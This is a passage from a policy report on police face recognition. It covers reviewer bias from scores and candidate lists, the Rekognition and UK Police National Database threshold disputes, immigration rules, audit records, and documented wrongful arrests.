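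In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to act as facial examiners. In one task, participants compared a security camera picture of an armed robber with three candidates supposedly found by software. The candidates had "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. In another task, the researchers instead assigned biographical information at random. All the candidates were lookalikes from the internet and presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

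| Information shown with the candidate | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A higher score made the same face look more like the robber, but it did not make participants more likely to pick that face. This counts against the simple claim that a high score makes people accuse the wrong man, although the study could have missed a moderate effect. Only 110 participants identified anyone in the score task, so the true share for the top-scoring candidate could be between about 26% and 43%. All three scores were also high, and most participants did badly on an attention check. The criminal record roughly doubled the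 share of participants who picked a candidate. About a quarter of the identifications in the second task were of a man who had been in prison at the time of the crime.

Showing people a decision has a clearer effect than showing them a score. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to rate pairs of faces on a scale from "absolutely certain" they showed different people to "absolutely certain" they showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and read that it came from a computer or from a human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label and the rest got the opposite one.

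The labels moved ratings by a full step on the seven-point scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to the same person. Volunteers who saw labels could still tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as those who saw none. But the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match, and "same person" in effect lowered that threshold. If a reviewer normally accepts 10% of lookalikes, lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would raise the share to 22%. Every face on a candidate list carries an implied label of this kind, because the software chose it.

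Telling people to ignore the software may not stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a fictitious algorithm that gave the wrong answer for 20% of face pairs. Participants did worse on those pairs even though the researchers had told them to ignore its answers. People rely on the algorithm more when they are rushed, as the paper's title indicates. They also rely on it more when masks hide part of the face, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022). A dark, angled photograph of a computer screen may well have the same effect.

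Even so, participants in Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (2022) were more accurate with an algorithm's help than without it, though they never reached the accuracy of the algorithm alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its mistakes, including mistakes on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people get right unaided. A police force would most expect a human reviewer to catch the errors on these easy pairs.

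### Trained examiners and candidate lists

The best evidence on professionals comes from fingerprints. Software searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, and an examiner compares the results in order. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) inserted 3,680 altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. When the correct print was lower on the list, its position also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. The study is small and does not involve faces, but the examiners believed they were doing real work, which makes it more persuasive than most laboratory studies.

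A person's job title is a poor guide to how well they match faces. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) reports that passport officers and university students both made one error in every five decisions on a standard test, even though the photographs were good and the two in each pair were taken on the same day. Specialist facial examiners have also struggled with candidate lists. In a study by White's team, summarised in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), examiners were right about 70% of the time when they compared a face with the eight most similar passport photographs from a collection of over a million.

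Argueta and colleagues also describe experiments by Heyer's team in which Australian government examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 faces. With longer lists, the examiners picked the wrong person more often and found the right person less often. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, the list had 243 faces.

Better software can also make the reviewer's job harder. Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older algorithms with lists from modern ones based on deep learning, and Argueta and colleagues report that reviewers did worse with the modern lists. They chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and were less likely to reject everyone when the person was not. This is probably because older algorithms rank some faces highly for similar lighting or pose, which a human can dismiss at a glance, while the wrong faces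 that a modern algorithm returns look like the person sought.

A force should still buy the better algorithm. Suppose the new algorithm returns the wrong person a tenth as often as the old one, but these people look so much like the person sought that reviewers accept 50% of them instead of 30%. The number of innocent people whom reviewers accept still falls by about five-sixths. However, reviewers may now catch a smaller share of the algorithm's errors, so the force should measure that share again after the upgrade.

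### Six ways to report the same result

The table uses the Cognitec test described earlier to compare ways a force could report two results, one with a top score of 0.82 and the other with 0.92. It assumes that one search in ten is for someone in the database.

| Form of report | Score of 0.82 | Score of 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Rank | First | First |
| Verbal band | Slight evidence against a correct match | Evidence for a correct match |
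| Likelihood ratio | About 0.6 | At least 120 |
| Error rate: non-mated searches that reach the threshold below the score (0.80 or 0.90) | 2.7% | At most about 0.75% |
| No score | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Chance that the match is correct* | *About 7%* | *At least 93%* |

Raw scores don't make clear how much 0.82 and 0.92 differ, because they look like a good result and a slightly better one. Seeing the score may not help people compare faces, either. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave Londoners a highly accurate system's real output for pairs of faces, one in ten of which showed different people. Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the similarity score or only the system's decision, although the form of the output affected how readily they answered "match".

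A rank is worse, because every search that returns anyone has a first-placed candidate, and the fingerprint study shows that rank influences even professionals.

Words are easier to read than numbers, but their accuracy depends on the data behind them, and the reanalysis by Aggadi and colleagues suggests that examiners' usual phrases overstate the evidence. "Match" is the most misleading word. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared face database, said that its results "are never 'matches'".

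Likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends, are the most defensible choice for a court because they leave the other evidence for the court to weigh. But a reader can easily mistake "this score is 120 times more probable if the match is correct" for "the match is 120 times more likely to be correct than wrong", which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. None of the experiments described above presented likelihood ratios to participants, so they don't show whether a detective would read one correctly.

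An officer may make the same mistake with an error rate, reading 2.7% as meaning that a match is 97% reliable. The officer needs the last row of the table, preferably as a count: "of 100 earlier results like this one, seven were the right person". The officer then doesn't have to combine any numbers, and the force can get the count from a checked sample of its own past results.

That count would be wrong for a court, though, because it reflects how often the force's searches succeed on average. A jury that has heard about an alibi or a confession should not start from that average. Detectives and courts therefore need different figures, and the person who compares the faces needs a third arrangement.

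### Withholding the score from the reviewer

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the most cautious system would hide all scores from the reviewer, shuffle the candidates and leave out biographical details. The US National Commission on Forensic Science likewise urged examiners to base their conclusions on the physical evidence alone. One reason is to avoid counting evidence twice. If a reviewer relies on a high score to declare that the faces match, a detective who sees both the score and the reviewer's opinion will treat them as two separate pieces of evidence, even though the opinion is partly based on the score.

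One objection to hiding scores is that a detective could not tell a weak match at 0.82 from a stronger one at 0.92. According to the ACLU, software used in Jacksonville in 2015, for example, assigned low confidence to a match to Willie Lynch, but an analyst sent officers his photograph and criminal history and presented him as the likely offender.

The objection is right about the detective but not about the reviewer, whose task is to compare two faces. Stewart and Kukucka address it with a compromise. The reviewer records a conclusion before seeing the score and may change it afterward, and the file keeps both versions. This doesn't prevent bias, but it lets a supervisor see when a doubtful reviewer became certain after seeing a high score.

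Shuffling the list discards the candidates' rank, which hiding the scores does not. Rank is useful because Cognitec's software nearly always put the right person first when that person was in the database. A reviewer who examines 100 faces in random order will probably make more mistakes than one who examines five, so a force should shorten the list before shuffling it. Criminal records are the easiest information to remove, because they add nothing to a comparison of two faces and did more harm than the scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

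Reviewers also need to be allowed to choose nobody. Unlike in a proper eyewitness lineup, every face on a candidate list belongs to a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. Stewart and Kukucka propose telling reviewers that the person they are looking for may not be on the list, showing them one candidate at a time, and adding faces that cannot be right, such as those of similar-looking people who died before the crime. A reviewer who picks one of these faces has certainly made a mistake, which lets the force track errors on an ongoing basis, as ordinary casework does not.

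### Training and blind second review

Training is the usual remedy, but many users have had none. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. But they describe the benefits of training as small and inconsistent. Practice helps only people who find out whether they were right, and reviewers never find out when detectives quietly drop their candidate. Professional examiners do seem more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which gives innocent people some protection.

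Skill at comparing faces is also different from resistance to bias. In the one direct comparison that Stewart and Kukucka found, misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. That study used a mock crime scene, so its relevance to faces is uncertain. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) found no link between people's scores on a well-known face memory test and their accuracy in the study's own task, so a single general test is a poor way to choose reviewers.

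It is better to test people on the work they will do. White and colleagues' report came from a workshop of researchers, police and officials, who agreed unanimously that people should count as experts only if they have proven that they perform well on representative tasks, whatever their training or experience. For a police force, the test would use blurred stills and lists from its own software, and many of the lists would not include the right person. White and colleagues also report that combining the decisions of the best people and the best algorithms gives the most accurate results. This is compatible with Carragher and Hancock's disappointing findings if the person and the algorithm decide separately, because a person who has already seen the algorithm's answer contributes less.

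The same reasoning applies to a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of lookalikes and 80% of correct candidates. If both must accept a candidate and their errors are independent, the pair accepts only 9% of lookalikes, but also only 64% of correct candidates. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a convincing lookalike tends to fool both people. The pair will therefore accept between 9% and 30% of lookalikes.

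Even this modest gain depends on the second reviewer not knowing what the first one decided. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels attributed to a human shifted volunteers' ratings as much as labels attributed to a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted humans less. A colleague who reviews a match already marked "confirmed" therefore provides little independent checking. Blind review is worthwhile wherever a result could lead to a stop or an arrest, and the force should report any disagreement to the detective instead of settling it in private.

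### A model search report

The example below is written for a detective and uses invented figures that fit the 0.82 result in the table. It leaves out the score, which stays on file with the rest of the search record for prosecutors and the defence. A force that has never checked its past results should replace the count with the sentence "The unit does not know how often results like this are correct."

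> This face search result is a lead to investigate, not an identification. On 3 March the unit used [software and version] to compare one still from a shop camera with 180,000 custody photographs. The still meets the unit's minimum quality, but the face is partly in shadow, and the person may not be in the database. The search returned three candidates, and this report concerns one of them, [name]. When the unit checked 200 earlier results of similar strength against evidence other than photographs, the candidate was the right person in 14 (7%). Two reviewers compared the photographs separately, without seeing the software's score, the candidate's record or each other's conclusion. One found some support for a match, and the other could not reach a conclusion. On this result alone, [name] is probably not the person in the still. Look for evidence that could rule [name] out, including where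 [name] was at the time, and record what you find. Do not describe this result as a "match" or give it as a percentage. If you mention it in a warrant application, attach this report in full, together with any evidence that points away from [name].

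## Checking who sets the threshold and whether it is applied

A provider can recommend a threshold, but the deploying organisation usually chooses it, and individual officers may be able to lower it or switch it off. Anyone who relies on a recommended threshold therefore has to find out who controls the setting and whether real searches use the recommended value. These questions were central to two disputes over police searches, one involving Amazon's Rekognition and the other Britain's Police National Database.

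### The Rekognition dispute

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition at its default confidence threshold of 80% to search 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for the 535 members of the US Congress. The software falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Eleven of the 28 false matches (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If race made no difference, 11 or more would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

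Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Wood (2018), the manager responsible for AI at AWS, wrote in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* that an 80% threshold suits many general uses but not public safety, and that police should use at least 99% and treat a match as one input among others. Amazon also ran its own version of the test at 99%, with about 850,000 faces in the database, more than 30 times as many as the ACLU used. It got no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*.

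Wood wrote that AWS "continue to recommend" 99%, but the company had published other figures. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* lists the early ones, and POGO's *About-Face*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a US watchdog group, continues the list into 2019:

| Date | Threshold | Where it appeared |
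|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 85% | Blog post by Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, about searching arrest photographs |
| 26 July 2018 | 80% | Rekognition's default, which the ACLU used |
| 26 July 2018 | 95% or higher | Amazon spokesperson's statement about police use |
| 27 July 2018 | 99% | Wood's blog post |
| Early 2019 | None | Washington County's searches, as reported by Gizmodo |
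| Early 2019 | 99% | Amazon's policy guidelines |

### Judging Amazon's reply

Wood was right that an 80% confidence threshold is a bad setting for police. The ACLU's result amounts to an FPIR of 5.2% on a small database. If the comparisons were independent, more than 80% of non-mated searches of 850,000 images would return a wrong face at the same threshold. The ACLU tested the default setting fairly, but its result doesn't show what the error rate would be at a 99% threshold.

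Amazon's own test is weaker evidence for the 99% threshold than it appears. By the rule of three, no errors in 535 searches is compatible with a false positive identification rate of up to about 0.56%. At that rate, a police force that searched a similar database for 10,000 people who were not in it could get false matches for about 56 of them. Only about 107 of the members of Congress were people of colour, so the upper bound for them is about 2.8%. The test therefore could not establish that the higher threshold had removed the racial difference in false matches.

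Amazon searched for 535 different people, so its searches were closer to independent than those in the Cognitec test. But politicians' public photographs are usually sharper and better lit than stills from shop cameras. The count of zero false matches also doesn't measure how many correct matches the threshold loses, because a threshold so strict that it never returned anyone would have produced the same count.

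Amazon had changed the database as well as the threshold, which makes the two results hard to compare. Searching its own 850,000 faces at both 80% and 99% would have isolated the effect of the threshold. Wood suggested that the ACLU's choice of arrest photographs might have skewed its result, but Biometric Update pointed out that Amazon gave no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake. Police databases consist largely of arrest photographs, so any such skew would affect Amazon's police customers too.

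The most serious objection comes from a Gizmodo report in early 2019 that the police in Washington County had no minimum threshold. Their system returned the five closest faces however low the scores, and Amazon had helped design the way they used it. Two days before the report, Amazon had repeated that police looking for persons of interest should use a 99% threshold.

Amazon then defended the arrangement. The AWS general manager for AI wrote that "every lead is reviewed", and a spokesman praised police who were willing to accept lower confidence in exchange for more leads. This position is defensible, since NIST treats searches without a threshold as standard in criminal investigations, but it makes the human reviewer the safeguard. Amazon could not also answer the ACLU by pointing to the 99% threshold, because one of its best-known police customers did not use it.

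Amazon again recommended a 99% threshold in response to an MIT Media Lab study, which had found that Rekognition made more errors when it classified women and people with darker skin. A threshold for matches does not correct those errors, because classifying a face, for instance by sex, is a separate function from matching it with another photograph. In a 2019 open letter with 73 signatures by POGO's count, AI researchers wrote that Amazon's blog posts had "misrepresented the technical details" of the study and the state of the field. They urged the company to stop selling the technology to police and called for tests under the conditions in which police would use it.

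In June 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition's face matching, and in 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. AWS's current documentation still includes both the moratorium and the 99% recommendation. The moratorium protects people far better than the recommendation does, because it does not depend on how police configure a search. However, it applies only to Amazon's customers, and the company can end it.

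### The Police National Database

A chief constable sets a single threshold for all British police forces searching the Police National Database, acting on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Jones (2026) explained that the aim is to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office procured the software but does not issue guidance on thresholds.

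The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021 and reported the next year that it returned seven times as many correct matches in tests. The same tests showed more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a review by the National Physical Laboratory that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under.

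The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. Wilding and Boffey revealed this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* in December 2025, drawing on the council's documents. A few days earlier, the Home Office had published the laboratory's findings and said it had acted on them.

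The chiefs did not dispute that the higher threshold had worked against bias. Their documents say that it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and that forces found a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". A missed match can leave a victim's case unsolved. The police also cited human review as a safeguard, since a trained user and an investigating officer both have to look at each possible match and seek other evidence. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

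That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a force can report a wrongful arrest only if it discovers the mistake, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a wrong match. The police ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, with human checks in place throughout. The chiefs would need to know how many wrong candidates reviewers reject to treat those checks as a substitute for the higher threshold.

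Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, said that police in England and Wales were "marking their own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

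The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that over 99% of mated searches succeed at the operational setting, which implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Keeping the threshold secret has no obvious benefit. A person whose photograph is already in the database can't lower their score by learning the threshold, and London's police publish the threshold they use for every live deployment.

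The official remedy is the new Idemia algorithm, which did much better in testing but has been delayed. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to become operational in 2026. In March 2026 Jones said that police would test it in the coming months. On 4 November the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could begin to adopt it "from next year". Police therefore still appear to be searching with the old algorithm more than two years after the chiefs learned of the bias.

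### Whether the police lost good leads or bad ones

The fall from 56% to 14% is the strongest fact in the forces' case, but it is a count of searches that returned someone, right or wrong. A threshold that removed only false matches would also reduce this count. These two invented cases produce exactly the reported fall for every 1,000 searches:

| | Mostly wrong matches lost | Mostly correct matches lost |
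|---|---|---|
| Mated searches | 120 | 500 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 119 | 450 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 441 | 110 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 110 | 135 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 30 | 5 |
| Correct results lost | 9 | 315 |
| Wrong results lost | 411 | 105 |

In the left-hand column, the chiefs gave up a large improvement to recover nine correct results. In the right-hand column, the higher threshold made the system nearly useless for finding offenders, so the chiefs had a good reason to reverse it.

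The laboratory's results support the left-hand column. In its test of the same software, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced TPIR only from 99.0% to 91.9%. If the NPCC's stricter setting was no higher than 0.90 and police photographs resembled those in the test, at most about 15% of all searches can have been mated (14/0.919), because only 14% returned anyone at that setting. At the old setting, 56 of every 100 searches returned someone. On those assumptions, at most 15 of the 56 can have returned the right person, and at least 41, nearly three-quarters, returned only wrong faces.

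The forces could argue that stills from security cameras score much lower than the laboratory's sharp photographs, so a strict threshold removes far more correct matches in casework. They may be right, but then the Home Office's figure of over 99%, which comes from the laboratory's photographs, doesn't apply to casework either. The police can't use the test to defend the system's accuracy while rejecting its implication that most of the lost leads were wrong.

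The NPCC could settle the question from its own records. It could draw a random sample of 400 searches made before September 2024 whose best candidate scored between the two thresholds, since these are the results the change removed. It could then establish who was in each picture from evidence such as fingerprints, DNA or a reliable witness who knew the person. Using old cases avoids opening new inquiries into people who are probably innocent. A sample of 400 would give the share of correct results to within about five percentage points.

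In some cases it will never be possible to tell reliably whether the match was correct. The NPCC should report these separately, because solved cases are more likely to involve a correct match. It would also need to break the results down by ethnicity, sex and age, which takes a larger sample. Arrest counts are a poor substitute because they leave out correct matches that detectives could not pursue, and a wrong match can also lead to an arrest.

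The analysis might also support a threshold in between, such as the 0.85 that looked like the best compromise in the laboratory's test. Or the police could make the stricter threshold standard and let a senior officer approve a lower one for a serious offence, with a written reason. That would keep the leads that forces most wanted without exposing people to weak matches in every minor case.

### Ways to control a threshold

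Both disputes arose because a threshold was easy to change and hard for outsiders to see. Other forms of control differ in how easily someone can weaken them:

| Form of control | Who can weaken it | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in documentation | Any customer, by ignoring it | No |
| Default setting | Any customer, by changing it | No |
| Minimum enforced by the software | Whoever administers the software | Only from a record of settings |
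| Contract term | The customer, if the provider does not check | Rarely |
| Published setting | The deploying organisation | Yes, if it publishes every change |
| Legal minimum | The organisation, if nobody inspects it | Yes, if an inspector reports publicly |

Advice on thresholds is the weakest safeguard, as the Washington County case shows. A default has more influence because many customers never change it, but this is harmful if the default suits other customers' needs. Amazon said during the dispute that Rekognition's default settings would not identify people with reasonable certainty. A provider that sells the same product for holiday photographs and criminal investigations would do better to have no default for identifying people, so that each customer has to enter a threshold and record the reason for it.

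Software can also withhold matches below a fixed score. Amazon could have done this for police customers it knew about, such as Washington County. But no single minimum suits every force's base rate, so the deploying organisation is usually better placed to set it. That holds only if the people running searches can't change the minimum, because a detective under pressure to solve a case should not also decide how weak a match can be.

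A provider's contract can require a police force to use a tested threshold, keep records and report errors. These terms are useful only if the provider checks compliance, and the provider has little commercial reason to suspend a paying customer. A public body that buys software is in a stronger position, because it can require the provider to supply error rates for each new version and forbid updates that change the scores unless the system is tested again.

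Publishing a threshold lets outsiders compare the setting with test results and object to a change, though it does not prevent anyone from lowering it. If the NPCC had published its setting in 2024, the reversal would have been public within weeks, and the ICO would have learned of the bias before late 2025. The published notice should also give the software version and the error rates.

### The immigration rules

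The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, from February 2026, commits immigration officers who use live face recognition to a threshold of 0.64, the setting London's police use. They must limit false alerts to at most one in 1,000 passers-by, keep a report of each match that raised an alert, and collect anonymous demographic data on false alerts. At the start of a deployment, staff volunteers on a test watchlist walk past the cameras to check that the system recognises them.

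These controls are worth having, but the limit on errors is too loose to stop an official from lowering the threshold. In Mansfield's test of NeoFace, a threshold of 0.56 had an expected false alert rate of about one in 1,500 with a watchlist of 10,000. An official could therefore lower the threshold from 0.64 to 0.56 and still meet the limit, although false alerts would become at least 16 times as common. The walk-past test would not detect the change either, because it measures missed matches, which become rarer at a lower threshold.

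The policy also says that watchlist size affects the number of false alerts less than the number of people scanned does. Its own table contradicts this, with a false alert rate ten times as high for a list of 10,000 as for one of 1,000. An official who relied on that claim might let a watchlist grow without rechecking the threshold. Because a police force supplies and manages the equipment, the Home Office needs that force's record of settings to know whether its own rule was followed.

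Version 2.3, dated 8 October 2026, extended the policy beyond criminal cases and deportation orders to administrative immigration enforcement. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) lists accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards among the new rules. The policy forbids enforcement action based on an automated alert alone, according to *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026).

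The same page quotes the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain and fears that errors in immigration records will put the wrong people on watchlists. No threshold can address this problem, because if the records wrongly list a woman as having no right to stay, a camera that recognises her has made a correct match. A stricter threshold would reduce her chance of being stopped only by making the system worse at recognising everybody.

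### Putting a minimum into law

Wood suggested in 2018 that governments specify the threshold police must use. A law requiring a 99% threshold would not work, because that number means something different on each system. A legal minimum has to limit error rates instead, and lawmakers have to choose the right ones to limit.

Virginia's 2022 law on police face recognition permits only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups. Requiring independent testing and attending to demographic differences are both sensible. But the 98% measures how often the software finds the right person, and the law sets no matching figure for how often it returns a wrong one.

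In the Cognitec results, a threshold of 0.70 would pass a 98% rule, even though a third of non-mated searches at that threshold returned a wrong face. A threshold of 0.90 produced no false matches but would fail, because TPIR was only 91.9%. Virginia's rule applies to the algorithm and not to a force's own setting, so it does not push forces towards low thresholds in this way. However, it also does not stop them from choosing a low threshold or searching without one.

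A better rule would require the upper bound on FPIR to stay below a stated limit for every demographic group, at the setting and database size the force uses. The force would have to show this again after each software change. Searches without a threshold can't meet such a limit, since their FPIR is 100%, so a law that permits them would need a separate rule for the human review they depend on.

The British government announced its own plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also promises independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of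 practice for police, and a separate code for private businesses such as shops.

An oversight body with access to the courts would be a great improvement on advice that forces can ignore. However, the announcement sets no limit on error rates and leaves the detail to the code. The events of 2024 suggest that the code should cover changes to the threshold as well as testing, because the police could otherwise choose a setting at which a tested algorithm performs badly. The National Physical Laboratory had already tested the software independently and found the bias, and the chiefs had already raised the threshold, but no rule then stopped them from lowering it again or required them to tell a regulator.

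The new algorithm makes this more pressing. Jones told Parliament that it "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias", which is true of the laboratory's test but leaves open which setting the police will choose. The code should require forces to publish the setting they choose and, before changing it, to notify the oversight body and provide evidence for the change.

### What an auditor should ask for

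An auditor should not accept a policy document as proof of how a force searches, because Washington County's practice differed so much from Amazon's advice. The useful evidence is in the software's own records:

| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| Log of every search, with the user, purpose, software version, threshold and returned scores | Whether any returned face scored below the stated threshold |
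| History of settings | Who changed the threshold, when, why and on what evidence |
| Searches run with no threshold or a lowered one | Their share of all searches, by unit and type of offence |
| Repeated searches in the same case | Whether officers edited the picture or lowered the threshold until someone appeared |
| Searches run for or by other agencies | Whether officers avoid the rule by asking someone with a looser setting |
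| Test results for the version and setting in use | Error rates by demographic group, with upper bounds |
| Outcomes for a random sample of returned candidates | The share that were correct, including those that detectives dropped |

A log should keep the settings used for each search. If it records only the current threshold, a force could lower the setting for a month, restore it before an inspection and leave no trace. Someone other than the officers who run searches should hold the log, and the software should prevent anyone from editing it.

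Even without a full log, the share of searches that return nobody is a good quick check. If a force claims to use a strict threshold but nearly every search returns a candidate, either the threshold is not in use or it is too low for the size of the database. In the British figures, 44% of searches returned nobody even at the lower setting, so some threshold must have been in use. A sudden jump in the share of searches that return someone is a reason to check the history of settings.

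Repeated searches raise the risk of a false match even if the official threshold stays the same. With an FPIR of 2.7%, five independent searches for a person who is not in the database would have a 13% chance of returning somebody. Searches using versions of one picture are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but an officer who brightens, crops and sharpens an image until a candidate appears still gets several chances at a wrong match. The log should link all searches in a case, including those that returned nobody.

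An auditor should also ask what share of each unit's searches ran without a threshold. A force-wide average of 5% could mean that one squad never uses the threshold and the others always do. Where the rules allow exceptions, a sample of the written reasons will show whether supervisors consider each request or approve them all. If a force cannot produce these records, the auditor should treat its searches as having no threshold and judge the force by its other safeguards.

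## Requiring other evidence before acting

Providers and police most often pair a threshold with the rule that a match is only a lead. A person must confirm it, and officers must find other evidence, before they arrest anyone. Amazon, the Home Office and Britain's police chiefs all cited human review when critics questioned their thresholds. The rule is a good one, and stricter versions of it might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. In several of those cases, though, police thought they had confirmation because a witness or a detective had agreed with the software.

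### The documented wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States up to March 2026 that followed face recognition errors. Most of those arrested were Black. By May, the ACLU had counted more than a dozen such arrests. Argueta and colleagues name nine people, including Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after witnesses wrongly picked them from photo lineups. Another of the nine, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after police ran a face recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

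These numbers are small compared with how often police use the technology. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests after face searches in their first five years of using it. But if just 1% of those arrests were of the wrong person, that would be 29 wrongful arrests in one city, more than most national counts. A case usually becomes known only if the arrested person or a lawyer finds out about the search, so the documented cases are better evidence of how confirmation fails than of how often it fails.

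In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police used face recognition software to compare a still from the shop's security video with about 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the ninth-ranked one, an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police put Williams in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. The police arrested Williams at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

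The contractor had not seen the theft, only the video, so her choice was another comparison of Williams's face with the same footage. The software, the examiner and the contractor could all make the same mistake because Williams looked somewhat like the man in a poor picture.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the software returned an old booking photograph of her. The victim picked her from a lineup that instead used an old driving licence photograph, although a newer one existed. This was better evidence than in Williams's case, because the victim had met the offender. But the software had selected Woodruff because she looked like the offender, so even an honest witness with a good memory might choose her.

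Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the victim's description did not mention a pregnancy, and the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Police held Woodruff for 11 hours, and the charges were later dropped. She sued but lost the case in 2025.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud when a face search led them to a grandmother in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. A detective compared the bank's footage with her driving licence and social media pictures and decided that her face, build and hair matched. Officers arrested her, and she spent nearly six months in jail, couldn't pay her bills and lost her home.

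The detective used more photographs than the software did, but still tested only whether she looked like the woman in the footage. Her lawyer later obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Police could have looked for such records before arresting her.

Some officers skip even a weak check. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation as evidence that officers routinely arrest the software's most likely match without investigating for themselves. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police use of face recognition, and "routinely" may be too strong for departments whose records nobody has examined.

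### What makes evidence independent

Likelihood ratios explain why agreement between the software and a witness can be worth so little. When a witness picks a suspect whom a face search has already found, the choice multiplies the odds by:

LR(choice) = P(witness picks suspect | right person, found by search) / P(witness picks suspect | wrong person, found by search)

A witness's choice from a lineup is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face search than when they found him through a tip-off. An innocent man found through a tip-off probably looks no more like the offender than the other people in a well-made lineup do. One found through a face search is there because he resembles the offender, so the witness is more likely to pick him by mistake.

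Two pieces of evidence are independent if, among innocent suspects, the first does not make the second more likely. A face match and a detective's view that the faces look alike are not independent. A face match and a record that the suspect's bank card was used near the scene usually are, because an innocent person's resemblance to the offender does not affect where that person shops.

Whether evidence is independent of a software match depends more on why the evidence exists than on when police find it. A bank record can be independent even if a detective looked for it only because the software matched someone. It is no longer independent if the detective searches years of records for any coincidence that fits and ignores everything else.

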